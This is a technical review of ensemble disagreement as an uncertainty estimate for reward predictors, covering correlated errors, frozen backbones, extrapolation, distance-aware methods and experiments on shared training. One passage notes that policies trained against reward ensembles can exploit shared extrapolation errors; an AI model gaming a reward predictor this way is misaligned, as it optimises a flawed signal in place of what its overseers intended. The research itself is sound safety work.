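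Finally, they tested whether better disagreement leads to better decisions. They used a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of four actions and sees a noisy reward. Each action had two features, and the amount of noise differed between actions. At each step the agent picked one ensemble member at random and took the action for which that member predicted the highest reward. The ensemble with only random starting weights lost by far the most reward compared with always choosing the best action. Adding prior functions reduced this loss substantially, and adding bootstrapping as well reduced it further. Giving noisy observations less weight somewhat helped the ensemble with priors but no bootstrapping, but the one with both still lost less. The model was linear, so the result mainly confirms that the theory's ranking of the three ensembles also holds for decisions.

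Taken at face value, these tests favour using prior functions for a reward predictor with few labels, and adding bootstrapping when the labels are noisy but not extremely scarce. Joint scores are still only indirect evidence about reward error, because they measure how plausibly an ensemble spreads its predictions over pairs of inputs rather than how well it ranks episodes by error.

### What the theory assumes

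Proposition 1 assumes that the prior is correct and that the model class contains the true reward. It also requires knowing the noise variance of every label. The Neural Testbed comes close to meeting the first two conditions because the ensemble networks and the prior functions have the same architecture as the network that generates the labels. Neither condition is guaranteed when the labels are a person's judgments of a robot's behaviour.

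The formulas above also imply that the members' covariance does not depend on the labels' values. In the linear model, $\hat\Sigma$ contains the inputs, the noise and the prior, but no $y_t$. The same is true of the part of a wide network's output that differs between members. (Resampling real labels is an exception, as the example with ten zeros and a 5 shows.) For a given set of labelled episodes, a smooth reward and a very irregular one would therefore produce the same disagreement. The disagreement measures how far an episode is from the labelled ones, using the distance implied by the model, multiplied by a scale that the designer chose.

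If the chosen scale is wrong, disagreement will be too large or too small. On the second axis of the example, where there are no labels, disagreement equals the assumed prior standard deviation of 1. If the true coefficient is 3, the error at $(0,1)$ is 3, but the disagreement is still 1. A few labels along the second axis would reveal the problem, which labels along the first axis cannot do.

A model class that doesn't contain the true reward causes a worse problem, because collecting more labels can make the ensemble more confident without making it more accurate. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) lists misspecified models, limited data and noisy optimization as sources of uncertainty, and warns that an estimate may account for only some of them. Suppose the true reward rises to 1 when the first feature reaches 1 and stays at 1 for larger values. With four labels averaging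 1 at $(1,0)$, the linear ensemble predicts 9.4 at $(10,0)$, an error of 8.4, with a disagreement of 2.4. With 100 labels at $(1,0)$, the prediction is 9.98, so the error grows to almost 9 while the disagreement falls to 0.5.

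## Why ensemble members can agree and all be wrong

The linear ensemble in the last example failed because no member could represent a reward that levels off. Deep networks are more flexible, but the members of a deep ensemble usually share an architecture and labels, and often a pretrained network, so they can still make the same mistake.

### Correlated errors

Suppose that member $m$'s error on some input is $b+u_m$. The bias $b$ is the same for every member. The random part $u_m$ has mean zero and variance $v$, and its correlation between any two members is $c$. We can split $u_m$ into a piece that all members share, with variance $cv$, and a piece of the member's own, with variance $(1-c)v$. The bias and the shared piece cancel when we compare members, so the expected squared disagreement is

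$$\mathbb{E}[s^2]=v(1-c)$$

When we average $K$ members, their own pieces partly cancel, but the bias and the shared piece remain in full:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar r-r^{\text{true}})^2\big]=b^2+v\Big(c+\frac{1-c}{K}\Big)$$

This is a special case of a decomposition that Ueda and Nakano published in 1996 and that *DICE* (2021), a method for making ensembles more diverse, restates for deep networks. If five members have no bias, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the expected variance between their predictions is 0.1 and the expected squared error of their mean is 0.92. The typical error is the square root of 0.92, about three times the typical disagreement, which is the square root of 0.1.

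| Bias | Variance | Correlation | Members | Squared disagreement | Squared error | Typical error ÷ disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.901 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 3.2 |

The last four rows all have a squared disagreement of 0.1, but their squared errors range from 0.02 to 1.02, so the spread of predictions can't distinguish these ensembles. Adding 95 members hardly changes the error, because averaging only reduces the part of the error that members don't share.

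The row with a correlation of 0.5 is close to ideal. Draws from an exact posterior, as in the linear model, have this correlation if we average over both the members and the possible true rewards, because every member's error is measured against the same unknown true reward.

A shared error can count as bias or as correlation, depending on whether we imagine redrawing only the random seeds or the labels too. If we keep the labels fixed, the members are independent, so $c$ is zero and any error due to the particular labels is part of $b$. If we also redraw the labels, some of that error moves into $c$, but disagreement between members doesn't measure it in either case.

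In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) prove that an ensemble of networks from the same family has the same bias as its average member. Mixing families can help. If one architecture has a bias of 3 and another a bias of 1, their mean has a bias of 2. Its squared bias is 4, while the two architectures' squared biases average 5. The difference of 1 appears as disagreement between the architectures. Most of the bias does not show up this way, because both architectures err in the same direction.

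Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, measured how much variance an ensemble misses when its members differ only in their random seeds. They generated data from a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where there is little noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. To estimate the full variance, they resampled the dataset 20 times and trained networks from ten different seeds on each sample. An ordinary ensemble of ten networks, all trained on one dataset, captured only the variance due to the seeds and so underestimated the total. Bootstrapped ensembles also underestimated it.

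In the same experiment, regularization kept the networks from learning the oscillations on the left, and the members agreed on a wrong curve there. This bias appeared as label noise because the members also learned noise variances that were far too large in that region. Someone who uses epistemic uncertainty to choose which points to label would skip this region, although the model most needs correcting there.

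Jiménez and colleagues advise treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds, but when the prediction is the ensemble's mean, the disagreement can exceed the error. In the first row of the table, the disagreement is more than twice the mean's typical error, because independent errors mostly cancel when averaged. If the members' errors aren't negatively correlated, however, the expected squared disagreement cannot exceed the members' average squared error.

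Different weights don't guarantee different predictions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently initialized graph networks, which process data on connected points, computed almost the same function. Even when a shift in the inputs increased their errors, ensembling them improved negative log-likelihood by less than 3%. The paper contrasts this with classic deep learning settings, so some architectures may make ensemble members more likely to agree, but the result doesn't estimate how large the effect would be for reward predictors.

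### Features that a frozen backbone lacks

People with few labels often freeze a large pretrained network, the backbone, and train only small heads that turn its features into a reward. This takes little compute and helps avoid overfitting, but it creates errors that no set of heads can reveal.

Head $m$ predicts $g_m(h(x))$, where $h(x)$ is the backbone's features for episode $x$. Suppose a robot earns a return of 10 for gripping a block and 0 for hovering just in front of it. If the backbone produces the same features in both cases, each head must give both episodes the same score, so its absolute errors on the two add up to at least 10. The disagreement between heads is also the same on both episodes, so it cannot be used to tell which one has the larger error.

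Suppose that half of the labelled episodes with these features are real grasps and half are not. Heads trained with squared error will predict about 5 for all of them, and each prediction will be off by about 5, however many heads there are. Bootstrapping gives each head a different mix of the two kinds, which makes the heads disagree by about $5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ such labels, which is 1.25 for 16 labels and 0.5 for 100. That disagreement is a reasonable estimate of the uncertainty about the *average* return of these episodes, but the error on each one stays near 5.

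Adding a prior function to the heads doesn't help either. Its input is $h(x)$, so it has the same value for a real grasp as for a hovering gripper, and training largely cancels it at features that already have labels.

Heads that also learn a noise variance would estimate it at about 25, which at least matches the squared error. But treating this error as noise wrongly implies that no improvement to the model could remove it. If all the labelled episodes are real grasps, even this clue is absent, because every head predicts 10 for the hovering gripper, with no disagreement and no estimated noise.

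Fine-tuning the whole network from one checkpoint removes the strict limit, provided that the raw input contains the missing information. Each member still gives the two episodes the same score at the start, because the members differ only in their new heads. But the episodes can produce different gradients in the earlier layers, so training can separate them. Training favors separating them if the labels include both kinds of episode. If the labels include only real grasps, any separation is a by-product of fitting other episodes, and it is likely to be similar across members because they start with the same earlier layers and fit the same labels. Fine-tuning therefore replaces a guaranteed failure with a correlation in the formula that may still be high and has to be measured by experiment.

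Randomized prior functions are more useful if each computes its value from the raw episode, through its own input network, instead of from $h(x)$. Suppose again that only the real grasp is labelled, with a return of 10. Two members' scaled priors are 1 and 2 for the real grasp, and 3 and 1 for the hovering gripper. To fit the label, their heads learn to add 9 and 8. The hovering gripper has identical features, so the heads add the same amounts to its priors, and the members predict 12 and 9. The mean is still wrong by 10.5, but the disagreement is 2.1 instead of zero, which marks the episode as different from the labelled one.

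A random prior with its own input can make the ensemble sensitive to features that the backbone ignores, but it contains no information about which of them affect the reward. How well it works therefore depends on what the random network responds to. A change in lighting alters most of an image and could easily produce more disagreement than a change in the few pixels between a gripper and a block. The separate input can also add error to the predictions, because the heads cannot cancel the priors on every labelled episode when several episodes have the same backbone features but different prior values.

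### Extrapolation beyond the labels

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output $\max(0,t)$ for an input $t$. Each unit is either off or linear, so the network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) in each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that if we keep scaling up an input, it eventually enters one region and never leaves, and from then on the output changes at a constant rate.

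In a classifier, the class whose score rises fastest then dominates the others. Hein and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the network's slopes, the predicted probability of that class approaches 1 in almost every direction. In a reward predictor, the same geometry makes the predicted reward keep rising or falling in a straight line, or stay flat, whatever the true reward does.

In the earlier example, the reward rises to 1 at an input of 1 and then stays there. Suppose five members predict straight lines from zero with slopes of 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and 1.1. At an input of 1, their mean prediction is correct and their disagreement is 0.07. At an input of 20, the mean prediction is 20, an error of 19, but the disagreement is only 1.4. Disagreement grows with distance in proportion to the spread of the slopes, whereas the error depends on their average.

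The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, but that the technique can in principle produce overconfident predictions there too. For real episodes, the more relevant question is therefore why the members would have similar slopes.

One reason is a misleading cue in the labels. Suppose the reward of a summary equals its quality, but in every labelled summary the length, in suitable units, happens to equal the quality. A linear predictor with weights $w_q$ on quality and $w_l$ on length fits the labels perfectly whenever $w_q+w_l=1$. Gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount until they satisfy this condition, so a member that starts at $(a_q,a_l)$ ends with

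$$w_l=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a_l-a_q)$$

If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, every member puts roughly half of its weight on length. The members then predict about 5 for a worthless summary of length 10, with a disagreement of 0.7, so the error is about seven times the disagreement. Starting weights with a standard deviation of 1 would produce a disagreement of 7, which is larger than the error.

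The problem gets worse if length is easier to learn than quality. If the network's features represent length three times as strongly as quality, then by the same calculation length accounts for 90% of the reward in an average member. Changing the random seed doesn't change which cue is easier to learn, so all members are likely to rely on length, and a single label on a long, poor summary would contradict all of them.

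Eisenstein and colleagues give this explanation for the failures they observed in ensembles of language reward models. Training a policy against the ensemble can move the policy's outputs to places where the members "erroneously extrapolate in the same manner". They suspect, but didn't test, that other methods without a measure of distance would fail in the same way, such as Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units to get varied predictions.

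Better Bayesian inference would not necessarily help. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, start with a thought experiment in which a model class contains only two functions, which differ everywhere. Data from a small region are enough to identify the correct one, and this removes all uncertainty, even far from the data. Uncertainty far from the data therefore depends on which functions the prior allowed.

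To rule out errors of approximation, they studied infinitely wide Bayesian networks, which are equivalent to Gaussian processes and so allow exact inference. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. With the RBF kernel, this correlation weakens steadily as the inputs get farther apart. As a result, uncertainty starts at the same level everywhere and falls only near the training inputs, so it stays high far from them.

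The kernel of an ordinary ReLU network lacks these properties. Its prior uncertainty varies across inputs, and D'Angelo and Henning found no clear relation between the kernel and the distance between inputs. On a simple dataset with two clusters, its uncertainty matched the location of the data less well than the RBF kernel's. Finite-width networks, sampled with a slow but accurate method, behaved similarly. In another test, two priors on the weights of the same network both fitted the data well but led to vastly different uncertainty elsewhere. An ensemble can therefore approximate the posterior well while its members still agree on inputs far from the labeled data.

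### Preference probabilities that saturate

Ensemble members can also appear to agree because of the scale used to measure their disagreement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 4 between two replies gives a preference probability of 0.982, and a difference of 8 gives 0.9997. If two members predict these differences, the sample standard deviation of their predictions is 2.8 in reward but only 0.012 in probability. If they instead predict −2 and 2, the standard deviation in reward is the same, but the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.54.

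For small disagreements, the relation is roughly

$$s_p\approx p(1-p)\,s_\Delta$$

where $s_\Delta$ is the disagreement in the reward difference, $s_p$ is the disagreement in probability, and $p$ is the average probability. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even comparison and about 0.0025 for a difference of 6. If the members extrapolate in straight lines with the same sign, $s_\Delta$ grows in proportion to distance while this factor shrinks exponentially. The disagreement in probability therefore goes to zero, even if the judge would actually prefer the other reply. Success classifiers for robot episodes have the same problem, since they pass a score through the same function.

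Computing disagreement from reward differences before converting them to probabilities is usually safer, but the labels barely determine how large a big difference should be. If a member predicts a difference of 4 for a labelled pair, its loss on that pair is already only 0.018, so raising the difference to 8 reduces the loss by less than that. Disagreement about the size of a difference matters much more if a policy will maximize the reward than if someone only needs to pick the better of two replies.

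### Measuring distance directly

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks used in place of engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement doesn't explicitly compare a new input with the training inputs. If the members happen to agree on an unfamiliar input, the method has no other way to flag it. An alternative is to design the uncertainty estimate to depend on the input's distance from the training inputs.

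*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) justifies this with a worst-case argument. Labels from one domain don't constrain what is true outside it, so the prediction with the best worst-case performance is the model's own inside the domain and a uniform distribution over all answers outside it. To approximate this, a model needs a rough estimate of how far an input is from the training data. Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty $u(x)$ is a monotonic function of that distance, under some meaningful measure of similarity.

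Their method, SNGP, needs only one network. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process that has an RBF kernel, so that uncertainty grows with distance between features. It also limits the size of the weights in the earlier layers, to keep distances between features in line with distances between inputs:

$$L_1\|x-x'\|\le\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le L_2\|x-x'\|$$

The upper limit prevents a trivial change in the input from causing a large change in the features. The lower limit addresses the missing-feature problem by preventing the network from giving the same features to two inputs that differ meaningfully. In tests on photographs and on requests to a chatbot, SNGP was competitive with deep ensembles in accuracy, calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs. It did not clearly beat them, so the theoretical weakness of ensembles doesn't always show up on standard benchmarks.

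Putting a distance-aware head on a frozen backbone would not provide the same protection. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on SNGP, the output layer's variance depends on distance in hidden-feature space. The gripping and hovering robots have identical features, so their distance in that space is zero. The lower limit has to hold in the backbone, and ordinary pretraining doesn't enforce it.

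Distance-based methods also miss other sources of error. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021), which extends SNGP, notes that the method covers uncertainty about the features but not about the network's parameters, which ensembles partly capture. Jiménez and colleagues add that distance-based methods don't account for systematic bias, so a model that is wrong in the middle of its labelled data will look certain there. They think methods that train a second model to predict the first one's loss are more robust to bias. But the second model has to learn from errors on held-out labels, and with only a few dozen labelled episodes, few can be held out.

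A model can also be accurate far from its training data. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data with a periodic pattern using two kernels, an RBF kernel and one that assumes periodicity. The periodic kernel had the lower test error (0.014 against 0.029, with wide error bars), but its uncertainty stayed low far outside the data. If the pattern continues there, the low uncertainty is justified, and a distance-aware method would select inputs for labeling that the model already predicts well.

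### When the order is right despite the wrong scale

One could object that errors of scale don't matter for choosing labels, which requires only the right order. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that deep ensembles consistently beat approximate Bayesian methods in independent benchmarks of calibration, accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Their apparent lead narrows once the individual members are well calibrated.

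The formulas for correlated errors show when the objection holds. If the bias is negligible and the correlation is the same for every input, the expected squared error is a fixed multiple of the expected squared disagreement:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar r-r^{\text{true}})^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}=\frac{c+(1-c)/K}{1-c}$$

With a correlation of 0.9 and five members, expected error is 9.2 times expected disagreement everywhere, so sorting episodes by expected disagreement also sorts them by expected error. Some bias can leave this order unchanged, provided the bias is larger where the members disagree more. In the example with five slopes, disagreement was too small by a factor of 13 at the distant input, but it was still larger there than at the input where the prediction was correct.

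Sorting episodes by disagreement can fail to sort them by error when bias or the correlation between members' errors is higher where disagreement is low. Suppose an ensemble has five members with no bias. On one group of episodes, their errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, which gives a squared disagreement of 0.5 and a squared error of 0.6 for the ensemble mean. On another group, the variance is 4 and the correlation is 0.95, which gives a lower squared disagreement of 0.2 but a higher squared error of 3.84, so sorting by disagreement puts the two groups in the wrong order.

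An archive of robot runs could well contain both runs filmed from odd camera angles and runs in which the gripper hovers. The odd angles might make ensemble members disagree without much effect on their mean prediction, while the hovering grippers produce a large error with no disagreement. Ranking runs by disagreement would then order the odd-angle runs tolerably well by error, but it would place the hovering-gripper runs below them despite their larger errors. Disagreement could therefore have a respectable rank correlation with error over the whole archive and still miss the hovering grippers entirely.

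D'Angelo and Henning found a related overlap using exact inference with an infinitely wide ReLU network trained to classify handwritten digits. The network was much more uncertain about one ordinary test digit than about one picture of clothing. They had picked the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain clothing picture, so the comparison shows only that the two groups' uncertainties overlap. The comparison is also about whether uncertainty reflects how familiar an input is, and the digit may have been hard to classify, which would justify high uncertainty.

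Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias separately, through held-out validation or expert knowledge. The held-out episodes have to include the kinds the ensemble will be used on, because bias and correlation can be low near the training labels and high elsewhere. In the gripper example, the error would not show up in any number of held-out real grasps, but one labelled episode of a hovering gripper would reveal it.

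## Experiments that vary how much the members share

The correlation between the members' errors depends partly on how much training and how many parameters they share. Researchers have varied both amounts in language models, image classifiers and a simulator for a walking robot. None of these experiments used reward labels, but they had known answers to test against, so researchers could measure what happened to the error when the members stopped disagreeing.

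### Branching from a common training run

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models that predict text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. They trained a parent model and started branches from copies of it saved after 1, 5, 25 or 125 bytes of training text per parameter. Each branch kept the parent's weights and optimizer state but trained on the remaining text in a different order. The parent and the branches all trained to the same total of 200 bytes per parameter. For comparison, the researchers also trained an independent model with different starting weights and a different data order from the parent's.

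To measure disagreement, they pooled two models by averaging their log probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to one. The spread $\rho$ is the amount by which this pool beats its average member:

$$\rho=\bar L-L(q^{\text{pool}})=\frac1M\sum_{m}\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q^{\text{pool}}_x\,\|\,q_{m,x}\big)$$

Here $L$ is the usual prediction loss and $\bar L$ is its average over the members. The right-hand side can be computed without labels and is zero when the members agree. The equation is the counterpart for predicted probabilities of the identity that splits the members' average squared error into the squared error of their mean and the variance between them. Spread behaves like a variance, so reducing it to a quarter roughly halves the disagreement measured as a standard deviation.

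The table shows how much of the independent pair's spread remained, across six model sizes from 0.8 to 170 million parameters.

| Shared part of training | Spread retained |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90–104% |
| 2.5% | 83–97% |
| 12.5% | 66–72% |
| 62.5% | 25–38% |

The share of the ensemble's spread lost to sharing is roughly $0.857\,f^{0.445}$, where $f$ is the shared fraction of training, so early shared steps remove the most spread. Sharing the first eighth of training removes about a third of it, and sharing half removes an estimated 63%. Early in training, either different starting weights or a different data order is almost enough to produce the full spread. Models that separate almost immediately stay nearly as diverse as independent ones, even though only their data order differs. When the starting weights already differed, changing the data order as well added only about 4% to the spread.

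In a comparison of two pairs of models, with 2.8 million parameters per model, sharing 62.5% of training reduced the spread from 0.0303 to 0.0075 bits per byte. The average member had a loss of 1.5421 in both pairs, but the pooled loss was 1.5346 for the related pair and 1.5118 for the independent pair, because the missing disagreement had become shared error. If we count the independent pair as uncorrelated, $c$ in the correlated-error formula rises from 0 to about 0.75.

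That trade-off should carry over to reward predictors, but the percentages probably won't. The branches kept training on the same task with plentiful data, whereas members of a reward ensemble usually share all of their pretraining and then learn a new task from a few labels, with new heads. The fitted curve can't be used for that case, because it predicts that 14% of the spread remains at complete sharing, where the models would be identical and have no spread. The experiment also used only one parent and one independent model at each size, so the ranges in the table don't show how much the results would vary between repeated runs.

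### Larger members

Earlier work had found that ensemble members can disagree less simply because they are large. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, showed epistemic uncertainty collapsing as models grow, in networks ranging from simple ones to large image models. He proposed that a large network already behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones. Two large networks would then each average many similar sub-models, and such averages tend to agree. Kirsch reproduced the effect with explicit ensembles of ensembles, and recovered some of the uncertainty by splitting a large model into diverse sub-models.

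The collapse is a problem only if the members' errors stay large. Suppose each member averages 25 sub-models, whose errors have a common bias of 1 and an independent part with variance 1. The variance between members is only 0.04, but each member's squared error is still at least 1 on average. If the common bias were zero, the members would agree just as closely, but because their predictions were nearly correct.

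Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that spread fell as public language models grew, but the loss that remained after pooling fell faster. In one model family, their fitted exponents imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the spread by 31% and the remaining reducible loss by 42%. In ensembles of larger models, the spread would therefore account for a larger share of the error, even though the members disagree less. The size of this trend depends on an estimate of how predictable text is in principle, which nobody knows exactly. The trend was also measured in language models, which have abundant data. A larger backbone for a reward predictor doesn't come with more reward labels, so the error from missing labels may not fall in the same way.

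The researchers also tested whether spread could locate errors at individual points in a text, using a larger model's predictions as a stand-in for the truth. For the largest models they tested in three families with independently trained members, a linear fit on spread explained 35%, 27% and 35% of the variation in error. The same fit on the entropy of one model's predictions, which needs no ensemble, explained 27%, 13% and 12%. But in their own small models, entropy was the better predictor at every size. Disagreement among fully independent members is therefore somewhat informative about error, but does not always predict it better than a single model's entropy.

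### A robot simulator with a shared trunk

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested ensemble disagreement in RWM-U, a published system that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot so that a policy can train on the predictions. Five members predict the robot's next state, and RWM-U subtracts their disagreement from the reward as a penalty. The members are small heads on one recurrent network, the trunk, and 89% of each member's parameters are the same in all five.

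Despite this sharing, disagreement ranked the errors well. Singh ran the released model on ten recorded episodes of 20 seconds each, cut into 20 non-overlapping stretches. For single-step predictions, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.83 across stretches. For 100-step forecasts, it was 0.90 across all individual steps.

The second figure is easier to achieve than it looks, because errors accumulate during a forecast and so even a step counter would rank them to some extent. Disagreement did beat the counter at every horizon where Singh could compare them. A stronger baseline was the size of the movement that the model predicted, which also needs no extra computation. On 70 shorter stretches, disagreement's correlation with error was 0.28 higher than this baseline's. On whole stretches at the longest horizon, 368 steps, disagreement was clearly ahead on rank correlation,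 but the difference in ordinary correlation was too small to resolve.

These episodes may have been part of the released model's training data, because nobody recorded which data it used. Singh therefore trained new ensembles of the same design, holding out each episode once. Disagreement again ranked errors better than the step counter did at all four horizons tested. This is better evidence that disagreement can rank errors on new data, although the step counter is a weak baseline.

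The disagreement was far too small relative to the error. In the released model, the average error after one step was 8.3 times the average disagreement, whereas a well-calibrated normal distribution would give a ratio of 0.8. An interval of one standard deviation either side of the mean contained the true value 16% of the time instead of 68%. After 100 steps, the ratio was 33 and the interval contained the true value 4.6% of the time.

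Part of the decline over longer forecasts came from the members also sharing inputs. After every step, the released code gave all five members the ensemble's mean prediction as their next input, so they never followed separate forecasts. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose to 33%. A reward predictor that scores recorded episodes doesn't use its own outputs as inputs, so the one-step results are more relevant to it.

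To test how much sharing a trunk worsens the uncertainty estimates, Singh trained five complete models independently. On four held-out stretches, their squared error after one step was 2.6 times what their disagreement implied, compared with 7.6 times for five heads on a shared trunk. At 100 steps, training the models independently improved the ratio of error to disagreement by a factor of 2.0. In a second comparison, with three independent models and 20 held-out stretches, the improvement was a factor of 1.8, and coverage was 6 points higher.

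These comparisons leave the effect of sharing itself unresolved. The independent ensemble had 3.5 times as many parameters, and its members were trained on the data in different orders. When Singh matched the number of parameters, the improvement was 1.8, too small for that comparison to detect reliably. With only four stretches, even a difference in the same direction in all of them would have an exact *p*-value of 1/8.

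Other differences in training mattered at least as much. On the same four stretches, error at 100 steps was 25.7 times the disagreement for the released model and 10.5 times for Singh's own ensembles, which also had a shared trunk. That gap is larger than the gain from making the members independent. The independent members were still overconfident after one step, so a shared trunk can't be the only reason the disagreement is too small.

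Fixing the scale with a few spare labels also worked only partly. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each forecast length on nine episodes and applied it to the tenth. For the released model, this restored the coverage of the 68% intervals, but the 95% intervals still contained only 84% of the true values at 100 steps, because very large errors were more common than under a normal distribution. For the retrained ensembles on unseen episodes, the correction was about right on average but failed in most individual tests. Coverage pooled over all the episodes was 67% at 100 steps, but only 72 of 180 separate tests had acceptable coverage.

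Heads on a shared trunk can order errors well, which is encouraging for reward predictors. But Singh's episodes all came from one robot with one gait on flat ground, contained no unfamiliar behaviour like the hovering gripper, and supplied 45 numbers to learn from at each timestep. An archive of mixed robot behaviour with one return per episode is a much harder case.

### Heads on a shared backbone with unfamiliar images

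Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to that case in the benchmark of uncertainty methods included with their software package, *probly*. They trained image classifiers and checked whether epistemic uncertainty was higher on images from other datasets. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

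Three of the ensembles had ten members each but differed in how much those members shared. The full ensemble trained ten separate networks. BatchEnsemble used one set of weights, which each member rescaled in its own way at every layer. SubEnsemble trained only ten linear heads on a single backbone. "Near" images resembled the training images more than "far" images did.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
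|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Full ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.875 | 0.905 | 0.751 | 0.761 |
| SubEnsemble | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.681 | 0.733 |

On CIFAR-10, the disagreement between linear heads did not help identify unfamiliar images. On ImageNet it helped somewhat, but less than the uncertainty of a single ordinary network. The full ensemble did best throughout, though its lead over the single network was often small. On ImageNet all ten of its members started from the same pretrained weights, so they were less independent than those on CIFAR-10.

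Hofman and colleagues also let each classifier reject its most uncertain images, using total uncertainty rather than disagreement, and measured its accuracy on the rest. On CIFAR-10, SubEnsemble scored 0.994, slightly above the single network's 0.993, so the failure would have been easy to miss in a test of the predictions.

The coin-flip result probably occurred because the linear heads all reached the same solution, as members of a regularized linear ensemble do without random priors or perturbed labels. With tens of thousands of labelled images, the 512 weights per class can also differ only slightly between heads.

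The result could be different with few labels. Sixteen labelled episodes can constrain a linear reward head in at most 16 directions. If the backbone supplies 512 features and the weights are not penalized, gradient descent leaves the other 496 directions at their random starting values. The heads then disagree about episodes that vary in those directions, much as they would with random priors. Adding a weight penalty and training for long enough removes this disagreement. Whether a shared-backbone reward ensemble shows any uncertainty can therefore depend on small details of training, but none of these details can make the heads disagree about features that the backbone lacks.

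The benchmark's results for label selection were more mixed. When disagreement determined which CIFAR-10 images to label next, the full ensemble averaged 84.3% accuracy over the labelling rounds and SubEnsemble 80.8%. On one synthetic tabular dataset, SubEnsemble beat the full ensemble by 84.7% to 78.3%, but a single network trained on randomly selected examples reached 87.5%. Accuracy in this test depends on the predictor as well as on which examples are labelled, so it doesn't measure the quality of the disagreement alone.

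### Separate adapters

Giving each member its own low-rank adapters varies more than the heads and adds few parameters. The pretrained weights stay frozen, and each member adds the product of two thin matrices to some of them. The rank, which is the width of the thin matrices, limits the changes the adapter can make to the weights.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze their parent models after 62.5% of training and trained two sets of adapters on the remaining text. Both members started with exactly the parent's predictions. By the end, the adapter pairs had 9–18% of the spread of independently trained pairs, whereas branches from the same point in which all the weights could change had kept 25–38%. A higher adapter rank raised the spread in the largest model but lowered it in the smallest.

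The adapters reduced disagreement compared with ordinary branching, but they didn't reduce error. The pool of two adapted models predicted worse than one model whose weights had all continued to train. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the adapters also started with a fresh optimizer, at a learning rate that the researchers chose on the smallest model and didn't adjust for the others.

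As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) reported more favourable results for adapter ensembles, with good diversity and calibration in classification. That study compared them with other ensembles on a shared backbone, whereas the language-model study compared them with independently pretrained members. Both findings can be true, because adapters could easily be better than separate heads for a reward predictor and still miss most of the disagreement that separately pretrained members would show.

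### Losses that reward disagreement

Another remedy is to add a term to the training loss that pushes the members apart. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a branch to minimise

$$L(q_{\text{branch}})-2\lambda\,\rho$$

where $\rho$ is its spread from the parent on the training text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward for disagreeing. The parent trained normally. With $\lambda=1$, the branch's objective is equivalent to minimising the pool's loss directly, so it has every reason to disagree where this would correct the parent.

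The table gives results for the 2.8-million-parameter models, in thousandths of a bit per byte. The spread is the members' average loss minus the pooled loss.

| Pair | Average member's loss | Spread | Pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary branch | 1542.1 | 7.5 | 1534.6 |
| $\lambda=0.25$ | 1543.2 | 8.9 | 1534.2 |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 1544.7 | 11.0 | 1533.7 |
| $\lambda=1$ | 1554.4 | 20.4 | 1534.0 |
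| Independent models | 1542.1 | 30.3 | 1511.8 |

At full strength, the penalty recovered more than half of the missing spread but almost none of the missing accuracy. Across four model sizes, it multiplied the spread by 2.30 to 2.72, but the members' own losses rose by 93% to 106% of the added spread. The pooled loss therefore barely changed, and at one size it got slightly worse. When the researchers averaged the probabilities instead of their logarithms, the pool got worse at every size.

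The branch mostly made new errors of its own. If the new disagreement had exposed errors that the two models shared, pooling the models would have cancelled some of those errors. On this evidence, the penalty raised only disagreement, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call it pointless.

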